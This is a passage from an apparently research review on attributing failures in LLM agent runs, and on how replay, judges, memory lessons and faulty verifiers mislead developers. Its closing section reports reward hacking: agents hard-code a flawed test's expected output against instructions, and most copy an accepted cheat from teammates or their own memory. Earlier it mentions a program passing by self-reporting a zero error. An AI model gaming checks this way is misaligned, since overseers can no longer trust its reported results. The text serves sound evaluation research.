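| 2–3 | Go to drawer 2 and open it | Redundant |
| 4–5 | Go to the countertop and take the knife | Necessary |
| 6–7 | Go to the sink and clean the knife | Necessary |
| 8–9 | Go to the side table and put the knife there | Necessary |

Opening drawer 1 depends on going to it first, so one replay was enough to label both steps. More steps depend on the visit to the countertop, because without it the agent can't take the knife, clean it or put it down.

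The test leaves deleted steps out of later reruns, which avoids the main problem with leave-one-out. If two steps do the same job, the test deletes the earlier one and keeps the later one, which is now necessary. The choice between them depends only on their order.

This test doesn't measure the contrast at the start of this section, because the agent never chooses its later actions again. The recorded actions go straight to the countertop, but the agent didn't know the knife was there when it searched the drawers. The search was reasonable, and redundant only in hindsight. A developer who stored the shortened run as a skill would lose the search procedure, which the next agent may need if its knife is in a drawer.

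The test also can't show whether reading something was necessary. In a replay of version two, the recorded refund calls already contain the right order numbers, so they would work even if the agent had never read the orders. Wen and colleagues therefore give the label "necessary" to every step that only gathers information. In version two, reading just the first page would get that label too.

Failed runs are a bigger problem. The test counts a step as necessary if the run fails without it, but version one already fails because it is missing a refund. Deleting a step can't add that refund, so every step would count as necessary, even a useless one. Deletion could repair a run that failed because it refunded one order too many.

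To get around this, Wen and colleagues train a small model on the labels from successful runs, then use it to find the first bad step in failed ones. On ALFWorld, the model agreed with 95% of the replay labels on successful runs. On failed runs, where a judge had to supply the reference labels, agreement was 85%. On WebShop, agreement was 88% on successful runs and 77% on failed ones.

With the full method, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO and 78.1% for GRPO. Its successful runs averaged 7.9 steps, compared with 11.3 for GRPO. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO, although replaying recorded actions takes little compute because it needs no language model. The labels don't explain all of the improvement, because the method also trains the agent on repaired runs. Leaving out those runs hurt performance more than leaving out the credit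 for individual steps.

### How reliable are the measurements?

If replay is the standard for judging other methods, repeating the measurement should give roughly the same answer. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B, using four steps from each of 43 runs, 172 in total. At each step, Zhang ran 16 continuations after the agent's original action and 16 after each of four alternatives. The step's contribution was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

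The two sets of contributions had a Pearson correlation of 0.736, but their Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the steps, was 0.330. They probably differ because a few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the order of the many small ones is mostly noise. So the measurements are decent for identifying steps with large effects, but a full ranking of steps would look quite different if someone measured it again.

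Rankings within a single run were more stable. Of 258 pairs of steps, 108 were tied in at least one of the two measurements. The measurements agreed on the order of 103 of the remaining 150.

Simple arithmetic shows why small effects are so hard to detect. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The average of four alternatives is more precise, because it uses 64 continuations. The standard error of the contribution is then

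√(0.25/16 + 0.25/64) ≈ 0.14

The 95% margin is about twice that, or ±27 points. So a step that raises the chance of success by 10 points usually can't be distinguished from one that does nothing. In the audit, only 3 of the 172 contributions were clearly different from zero.

Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take about 480 continuations for each of the five actions, or 2,400 for one step. Reruns for every step of a 60-step run would take 144,000. Success rates close to 0% or 100% require fewer continuations, but still far too many for routine use.

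Zhang also tested whether replay could rescue 30 failed runs. From four steps in each run, Zhang selected the one where the model had been least confident in its action. Zhang then used the first set of continuations to choose an alternative action at that step and the second set to measure the result. Success was 8.54 points higher than after repeating the original action, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6 points.

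That result supports the choice of action, but not the choice of step. When Zhang picked the step at random but chose the alternative action as before, success was 3.33 points lower, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The audit's 30 runs are too few to show whether the confidence score finds the right step better than chance.

Using success counts to pick the alternative action, instead of taking the first one on the list, added 7.5 points in the original test. In a follow-up on the same failures, it added only 0.8 points, which was within the noise. The follow-up changed several things at once, including using the scores to choose from all the eligible steps, so it's unclear why the gain shrank.

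In the audit, a 72B model acting as a judge scored each step as −1, 0 or 1. Within a typical run, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the steps' contributions as estimated from an earlier, smaller set of replays. That is better than chance but far too weak for choosing which single step to store.

### When a run can't be replayed

Some actions have irreversible effects. If the agent in the refund run has emailed the accounts department, restoring the database won't remove the message from anyone's inbox, and each replay could send another. Refunds through a real payment provider cause the same problem. Websites also change on their own, so a replay a week later may find different prices or a missing page. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, identifies hidden state as another obstacle and notes that a run can't be reconstructed from its text alone.

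Wen and colleagues are more optimistic and count web search among the tasks that an agent can replay exactly. That's reasonable for a fixed collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, but not for the live web.

The usual solution is to run the agent in a copy of its environment. In the back office that Canale and Soulis built, emails go to a simulated outbox, and a program can restore the outbox, the orders and the stock. Before changing anything, the program repeats the earlier actions and confirms that every result is identical to the recorded one.

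Rerunning the same commands in real software doesn't always produce the same result. Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands from their coding runs in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the system. After each step, they compared the output and the changed files, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. Only 70 of 94 runs matched at every step. They excluded the others, so their results describe only runs that behave the same way twice.

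Editing the log doesn't undo what the agent did. Suppose the agent refunded an order that wasn't a duplicate. If a developer deleted that step from the log and let the agent continue, the money would still be gone from the shop's account. The agent would be working from a history that doesn't match the database, which might never happen in a real run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that such a test can measure how the log influences the agent, but not the full effect of the mistake. To measure the full effect, the developer also has to restore the database to its state before the refund.

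## How well do language models find the responsible step by reading the log?

When replaying a run is impossible or too expensive, a developer can instead give the log to a judge and ask which step was responsible for the failure. Researchers call this automated failure attribution and mostly study it in teams of agents, where several language models with different roles, such as planner, web searcher and programmer, take turns. The judge has to name both the responsible agent and the step. Naming the agent is easier because a team has only a few agents, and the judge can name the right agent even if it picks the wrong step by that agent.

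### Three ways of asking a judge

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of the decisive error appeared in the discussion of replay, published the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, which averaged about ten model calls. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and averaged about 29 calls. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours finding the decisive errors, and marked 15% to 30% of their own annotations as uncertain.

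The study compared three ways of asking:

- **Whole log at once:** The judge reads the entire log and names the agent and the step in one answer.
- **Step by step:** The judge reads one more step at a time and says whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** The judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

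In a binary search, one wrong answer sends the judge into the half of the log without the error, and the search never returns to the other half. A 29-step log takes about five questions, so a judge that answers each one correctly 80% of the time finds the right step in only 33% of logs (0.8⁵). In the step-by-step method, a false alarm stops the judge too early. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the decisive error is at step 20, it reaches that step in 38% of logs (0.95¹⁹). Reading the whole log at once avoids both problems, but the judge then has to pick one step out of a long text in a single attempt.

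GPT-4o named the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, averaging 53.5%. It named the responsible step most accurately when it went through the log step by step, but averaged only 14.2%. Each figure is the average of four results, covering short and long logs, with and without the gold answer.

### Judges with and without the gold answer

The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the responsible step. The short logs come from the automatically assembled teams, and the long ones come from Magentic-One.

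| Way of asking | Short logs, with gold answer | Short logs, without | Long logs, with gold answer | Long logs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The gold answer had mixed effects on step-level accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues write that it always helps. On short logs, it added 10.2 points to the step-by-step method and 7.4 to binary search. The other four differences are all under two points, and in two of them accuracy fell. These four are probably noise, since a single long log changes the score by 1.7 points. For naming the responsible agent, the gold answer helped in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 15.5 points.

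Without the gold answer, all three methods did worse than random guessing on the short logs.

### Asking newer models

Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, put the question directly to five recent models and got these step-level results on Who&When:

| Model | Short logs | Long logs |
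|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

Judging by the percentages, these scores cover only 63 of the short logs and 28 of the long ones, so you can't compare them directly with results on all 184. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because the best and worst models are only four logs apart on the long logs.

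Part of the progress since 2025 comes from better ways of prompting the models. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a GPT-4o judge found the responsible step in 30.2% of the short logs and 17.2% of the long ones, more than in any of the 2025 tests. A program that only looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task also scored 17.2% on the long logs, but it scored 12.7% on the short ones.

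Zheng and colleagues also found signs that small models' internal activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe picked the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while asking the model succeeded in 14.3% at best. Unlike the model, the probe was trained on other labelled logs from the benchmark, so some of its advantage may come from learning where errors tend to be.

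### What full traces add

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the responsible step from such a log. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant (April 2026), includes these inputs in each trace, along with a description of how the system is built. It has 220 failed runs from two teams of general assistants and one coding agent.

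Their best method without reruns uses an agent as the judge. The agent looks through the outputs of all the steps, can open the full input and output of any step, and submits an answer. With GPT-4o and the gold answer, it found the responsible step in 30.3% of runs. The strongest of the simpler methods, which reads the whole trace at once, found it in 28.1%.

Accuracy depended far more on the extra information than on the method. Removing the inputs and the system description cut the agent's accuracy from 30% to 17% and the simpler method's from 28% to 16%. A developer who wants to know which step failed should therefore start by recording everything each agent reads.

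The gold answer helped every method here. Without it, average step-level accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% for the agent and from 28.1% to 22.7% for reading the whole trace. For the coding tasks, which have no single reference answer, the judge received the test results instead. The step-by-step method, which was the best at naming steps in the 2025 study, scored only 16.7% even with this help. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer traces overload a judge that must reread a growing log at every step.

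### Training a small model to find the error

Another approach is to train a model specifically for this task, as *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses TracerTraj, a collection of coding, maths and general agent runs from six systems, with 3,208 runs for training and 790 for testing. The network represents each step as a list of numbers, combines it with separate summaries of the neighbouring steps before and after it, and adds information about the agent that took the step. It then estimates the probability that the step is responsible.

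DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read the log with no training for the task, found the responsible step in 32.7% of the test runs. The trained models did better. StepFinder, the strongest baseline, found it in 52.7% of runs, and ASCon found it in 63.3%. ASCon led on coding and general tasks and tied on maths.

ASCon did less well on logs from other sources. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on Who&When without further training, it found the responsible step in 20.1% of runs, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.3%. But when they added ASCon's probabilities to DeepSeek's prompt, DeepSeek found the step in 43.5% of runs. The two probably make different mistakes, and the probabilities give DeepSeek a shortlist of steps to check. Adding the probabilities also improved the scores of four other judges by 3 to 14 points.

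Scores from trained models call for caution. TracerTraj's labels come from an automatic process that replays runs and injects errors, and a model trained on injected errors may learn to recognise the injection instead of the mistake. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found this problem on a different benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), whose 12,326 failed runs come from replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the injections that turned a success into a failure.

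In the benchmark's simulated household tasks, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Judges trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9.

They didn't audit TracerTraj, so it's unclear how much of ASCon's 63.3% depends on cues like this. But ASCon also improved other judges on Who&When, where the errors occurred naturally, which suggests that it learned more than these cues.

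### Tracing how an error spreads

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) try to separate the cause of a failure from its consequences. Their method, EMFA, has GPT-4o work out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It follows these links back from the wrong answer, then reads forward to mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. This gives at most four candidates, and the model judges, without rerunning anything, whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

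On all 184 runs of Who&When, without the gold answer, EMFA found the responsible step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones. The strongest baseline, CHIEF, which also builds a graph of causes, scored 45.6% and 29.3%. The lead on the long logs is only two runs out of 58, so it's weak evidence that EMFA is better than CHIEF. Both scored far higher than the plain GPT-4o judges of 2025.

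Most of EMFA's accuracy comes from following the error. When Liao and colleagues kept only the search for loops, accuracy on the long logs fell to 1.7%. When they removed that search, accuracy was 31.0% on the long logs, almost as high as with the full method, but dropped to 33.3% on the short logs. EMFA did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, scoring about 40% on the short logs with each. Perhaps its prompts suit GPT-4o better.

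### Why the task is hard

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may show up only many steps later. In TraceElephant's runs of Magentic-One, judges found 52% of the responsible steps that were in the last third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. The early mistakes were often in the plan, such as dividing the task badly or giving a job to the wrong agent, and nothing visibly failed until an agent acted on the plan. In the benchmark's other two systems, judges did about equally well on early and late errors.

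A wrong step can also look reasonable. The comparison in version one of the refund run seems a sensible way to find duplicates, and a judge can identify the problem only from the matching delivery addresses in an earlier step. Xu and Gao give a similar example from a household task. The agent reports that a book is ready to be placed, which seems fine unless you remember that it had earlier failed to find the book.

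Most failed runs contain several errors, and a judge has to decide which one caused the failure. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 148 agent runs in which annotators marked 841 errors, almost six per run. Many errors do no harm because the agent corrects them, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) argues that this becomes more common as agents get better at repairing their mistakes. So the first error in a log may have nothing to do with the failure.

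Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information to identify the responsible step. Suppose one agent finds the orders to refund and passes a list to another, which issues the refunds. If a duplicate order isn't refunded, either the first agent left it off the list or the second ignored it. A reader can't tell which if the log omits the second agent's input.

### Do the annotators agree?

An accuracy score treats the annotators' choice as the right answer. On TraceElephant, three annotators first labeled the runs independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like Cohen's kappa), was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Each run therefore has a single label, and a judge that picks an answer the annotators narrowly rejected scores zero for that run.

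In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the low scores to this. They had three experts examine every step of 289 failed runs and mark any step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreements were about strategy. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

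They then let judges name several steps and scored how closely the judges' rankings matched the experts', with 1 being a perfect match. On long logs, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, against 0.13 for a random ranking; on short logs, it scored 0.79, against 0.31. Combining answers from different models raised the best score on long logs slightly, to 0.50. In and colleagues conclude from this that the models are capable and that the older benchmarks were at fault.

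That conclusion goes too far. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may have disagreed about minor faults while agreeing about the main one. Ambiguity also doesn't seem to fully explain the low scores. Suppose 30% of the logs in Who&When, the highest share any annotator marked as uncertain, had two equally good answers. A perfect judge would match the label in about half of those and all of the rest, scoring about 85%, far above any result so far.

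Injected errors provide another test, because their location is known. On the household runs in *Who&When Pro*, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each found between 56% and 59% of the errors. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in the benchmark have several accepted answers, but the models clearly still miss many errors whose location annotators have no reason to dispute.

If two methods are three points apart on a few dozen logs, a handful of debatable labels could reverse their order. The order can also depend on how the failures arose. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural failures, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that reads the words of one turn at a time. Both scored 50.3% overall, but the classifier scored higher on injected errors (65.7% to 48.1%) and GPT-4.1 scored higher on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). The result on natural errors is more relevant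 to a developer who wants to diagnose real failures.

*DeFA* also measures how often a judge picks a step within one or three steps of the right one. A near miss is useful to someone who will read that part of the log anyway, but less useful to a program that stores or deletes subtasks automatically, because a neighboring step may belong to a different subtask.

### Finding the parts that worked

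All of these results come from failed runs. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs and left out the 160 that passed, and Who&When also contains only failures. The judge starts from a known failure and has to locate the error. These scores don't show how often a judge would report an error in a run that has none, or whether it would detect a flawed subtask in a run that passed, such as the one-page search in version two of the refund run.

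They also don't show whether a judge can pick out the sound subtasks of a failed run. A judge can correctly identify the comparison as the faulty step in version one without assessing whether the page loop before it or the refunds after it were done properly. Counting correct labels wouldn't help much either, because a judge that labels every step sound in a 29-step run with one faulty step is still about 97% accurate.

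A developer who keeps every subtask before the step that the judge picks as responsible can store a flawed subtask or lose a useful one when the judge picks the wrong step. For example, the developer stores the flawed comparison if the judge picks the email in version one, and throws away the page loop if it picks the first request for orders.

There is only limited evidence on the reverse task. The judge in Mohammadi's refund desk raised no false alarms on clean runs, but Mohammadi had planted the errors and fixed the correct procedure in advance. The *TRIAGE* audit covered few steps, and the verdicts of the judge that Haiyue Zhang tested agreed only weakly with replay. The model that Wen and colleagues trained predicts whether a step was necessary, but a necessary step can still be flawed.

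Outside agent runs, *CatchBench* mentions ProcessBench, in which a judge reads a solution to a maths problem and either names the first wrong step or says there is none. This tests for false alarms, but a maths solution has no tools, hidden inputs or teammates.

None of these studies has experts decide whether each subtask in ordinary failed runs was correct given its inputs, and then uses those labels to measure how often a judge is right when it calls a subtask correct. The 289 runs from In and colleagues come closest, because three experts examined every step. But the scoring leaves out the steps that no expert marked, which are the ones a developer would most want to reuse.

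## How can a run with a known outcome still teach the wrong lesson?

A developer can misread a run even when its verdict is correct. A sound step sometimes fails through bad luck, and a model that has seen the gold answer may record that answer as the lesson instead of a method for finding it. Verdicts can also be wrong because the verifier is faulty or the agent cheated.

### What one failure says about a step

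Suppose 90% of an agent's steps of a certain kind are sound, so the odds that any one of them is sound are 9 to 1. Runs fail 15% of the time after a sound step, for reasons that have nothing to do with it, and 40% of the time after an unsound one. To update the odds after a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of the two failure rates:

odds = 9 × (0.15 / 0.40) = 3.375 to 1

This is a probability of 3.375 / 4.375, or about 77%. Counting runs gives the same answer. Of 1,000 runs, 900 contain a sound step, and 135 of those fail. The other 100 contain an unsound step, and 40 of those fail. A developer who wrote a lesson to avoid the step after each of the 175 failures would be wrong 135 times.

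If the failures are independent, each further one multiplies the odds that the step is sound by 0.375. The probability that it is sound is still 56% after two failures in a row, and falls to 32% after three. A pass isn't conclusive either, since 60 of the 825 passing runs contain an unsound step.

The error message can be more informative than the verdict. If a call fails because a server was briefly unavailable, and this happens equally often after sound and unsound steps, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

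People often judge a decision by its result instead of by the information available at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this outcome bias in 1988. Language models that write lessons from finished runs can make a similar mistake.

### Lessons written from bad luck

To measure the effect of luck on lessons, Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, invented 256 small worlds. Each has a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that can do it at the same cost. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool shows that one succeeds 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The gap is large enough that one more result can't change which tool is the better choice. The experiment works as follows:

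1. A scripted agent uses one of the tools. Nakayashiki decides in advance whether the call succeeds or fails with a temporary error.
2. A language model writes a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system.
3. A fresh session of the same model sees the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then names the tool it would call first in the next run.

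In a test of eleven models that produced 90,084 answers, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given a lesson written from a chance failure of the better tool. The rate was 0.4% when they were given either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. Every session included the same log and information about the failure, so the lesson added no new evidence about the tools.

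The lesson did its damage only in combination with a reported failure. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool in just 0.2% of cases. Nakayashiki's main measure therefore compares how much the previous result mattered with the lesson and with the irrelevant note:

(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 points

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures are independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the rest. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. The 4.2 points are therefore the better estimate of how much the lessons increased outright errors.

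Some of the lessons that misled an agent contained reasonable advice. In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. The next session applied this to a new run and started with the worse tool. All three misleading lessons that Nakayashiki prints follow this pattern, but the study didn't count how common it was.

### Changing the instructions for writing lessons

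ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successful and failed runs. The instructions for failures tell the model to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed", which implies that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki tried two changes. The first adds three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome. The second uses a single instruction for both outcomes and allows the model to write that nothing needs to change.

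The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, judging the decision | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
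| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The other five models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading any of these lessons, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 5.1% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 3.1% under the original instructions. One of Opus 5.5's lessons described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the tool. But each model read only its own lessons, so it's unclear whether the better models write sounder lessons or are harder to mislead.

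Both changes helped on average, although neither did much for Mistral Large 4. A writer who learns from them to ignore single failures might also ignore one from a tool that has broken. This experiment couldn't detect that problem because none of its failures meant that a tool had become less reliable, so ignoring them was always right.

Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given the irrelevant note. This is reassuring only for agents with a log like the one here, which showed the worse tool failing in at least 30% of its runs. In version two of the refund run, the agent read one page of orders and passed, and it has no record of past failures to weigh against the lesson.

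The worlds are also much simpler than real work. In each session, the agent read one lesson once and named one of two tools without running it. A real memory may contain hundreds of lessons, and an agent rarely has reliable success rates to check them against. The study shows that a lesson drawn from an unlucky run can lead to a bad decision, but not how often this happens in practice.

### When the gold answer ends up in the lesson

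A developer might show the gold answer to the model that writes lessons, so it can work out what the agent should have done. In *Hippo* (2026), Song, Wu and colleagues describe how this went wrong in an early version of their memory system. They tested it on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites.

One task asked which repositories with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to. The gold answer was "N/A", meaning there were none. The writer could see this answer and wrote a lesson telling agents to return N/A if no repository had enough stars. Agents retrieved the lesson for three related tasks and answered N/A each time, although the gold answers were actual repositories. All three tasks failed in all eight attempts.

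The lesson is literally correct, because N/A is the right answer if no repository has enough stars. But it doesn't include a way to check whether any repository does, which the next agent needs much more than the old answer.

A later version of the system produced a more useful lesson, which told the agent to open its list of projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With that lesson, the same three tasks succeeded in all eight attempts. Song and colleagues had both hidden the gold answer and stopped using successes that a judge considered lucky as positive examples. Either change, or the two together, could explain the better lesson. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the same tasks with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

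The judge flagged 412 of the 7,937 accepted runs on this benchmark as lucky successes, right for the wrong reasons. In 192 of them, the gold answer contained "N/A" and the agent gave no final answer, which the verifier counted as a match. In an audit of 100 flagged runs, two people reached a shared conclusion on 94 and agreed with the judge on 86 of those.

Replacing the judge with plain pass-or-fail labels lowered the success rate by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. The change also removed the judge's explanations of failed runs, so the drop doesn't measure the harm from lucky successes alone.

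Those explanations can leak the answer. In the current system, the writer no longer receives the gold answer, but the judge does, and the writer reads the judge's diagnosis. In one task, agents had to find how much a customer had spent on food in March 2023, and all eight attempts failed. According to the diagnoses, the agents had left out part of the shipping costs, so the lesson for later agents was to add each item's share of those costs.

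On a similar question about home decoration, agents without memory answered $260.69 and failed every time, while agents with the lesson added $5 for shipping and passed every time. On another similar question, agents used the same lesson and failed all eight attempts because the gold answer didn't split the shipping equally. The question "How much did I spend?" doesn't specify whether to include shipping or how to divide it. The lesson mostly taught the agents how this benchmark's answer key treats shipping, which may not be what a real customer wants.

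A developer can avoid this kind of leak by telling the model that writes the lessons whether an attempt succeeded, without revealing the correct answer. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, using GPT-6-Astra to control simulated robots. After each practice attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded and its score, then rewrote its lessons. The practice scenes were separate from the test scenes, because feedback on test scenes can also leak into a memory. On 510 test scenes, the finished lessons raised the success rate from 46.7% to 81.7%.

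Known outcomes can therefore be very informative even without a gold answer. Robot control may be unusually favourable, though, because the camera images often reveal the mistake, such as a gripper missing a peg. An agent that never requests the second page of orders leaves a log in which nothing looks wrong.

### When the verifier is wrong

If a verifier rejects correct work, the model that writes lessons looks for a mistake that isn't there. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found many such cases. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems for review because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required a particular implementation and failed other correct fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the problem description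 didn't mention.

In one problem, taken from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A correct fix that uses a different name therefore fails as soon as the tests start. The lesson drawn from that run would probably be that the fix was wrong.

A pass on such a problem can be just as misleading. In a problem from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed after recalling in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A developer looking for a reusable procedure in that run would credit the steps for something the model had memorised.

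OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the benchmark's tests had the opposite fault and passed incomplete fixes.

That fault is also common on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's problems and reran the top 30 agents' solutions. About one in five solutions that had passed now failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

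Stricter tests can also give wrong results. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examines 90 Django patches that passed the original tests. Strengthened tests rejected 60 of them and accepted 30, but closer inspection showed that 11 of these results were wrong. Eight correct patches had been rejected, mostly because a test required a detail that the problem description didn't specify, and three incorrect patches had been accepted.

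### Faulty verdicts in training and in memory

Faulty tests affect training less than one might expect. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models audit SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for reinforcement learning. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that followed the task description.

In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a 9B model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two team members checked 45 of the flagged test conditions by hand. Both agreed with the flag on 33, including all eight from never-solved tasks, so the 20% may be somewhat too high.

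Tasks that every run fails are the most likely to have faulty tests, but they do little harm in training because GRPO gets no training signal from them. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved were more of a problem. They supplied about a fifth of the groups that did produce a signal, and in those groups GRPO could reward a run for happening to match a detail that nobody had asked for.

Training on audited tasks instead of the original ones raised scores by 2.4 points on new problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that were never solved, a common shortcut, gave no such gain. About a quarter of the passing patches were wrong, but adding tests that caught a quarter of those made no detectable difference to the trained model.

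GRPO gets no learning signal from a task when all its runs receive the same verdict, but a model can write a lesson to memory from any failed run, even when every other run failed too. For the never-solved tasks in that sample, about three-quarters of the lessons would come from tasks with a test that rejects correct fixes.

The 9B model failed all eight attempts at one task whose description left out a requirement. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence stating it, the same model passed seven of eight. Anyone who blamed the original failures on the model's way of working would have drawn the wrong lesson, because the main cause was the incomplete description.

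Developers also mistake verifier defects for model failures. While building a benchmark for repairing and rebuilding software, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found 28 defects in their verifiers, 24 of which rejected correct work. They had initially blamed the model for all but one of the 28. They recommend investigating cases where independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the verifier. This advice is also useful for anyone who stores lessons, since eight identical "mistakes" may point to a faulty test.

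One of the two defects that let incorrect work pass was in a task to build a fluid simulator, where the verifier trusted a number that the submission reported about itself. A 134-line program could copy formulas from the specification, report one of its error measures as zero, and pass without simulating anything.

### When a cheat passes

Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a good verdict by exploiting a flaw in the verifier. A developer who reuses the accepted work may pass the exploit on to later agents.

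Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one visible test expects the wrong result, so every correct program fails it. An agent can pass by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected value, but the instructions forbid this and ask the agent to stop and explain the problem. A memory built only from passing runs would therefore contain no correct solutions to these problems.

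In the main experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

This file is a team's shared record, not a long-term memory. In a variation closer to memory, Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. All 84 copied it when it was presented as a teammate's work.

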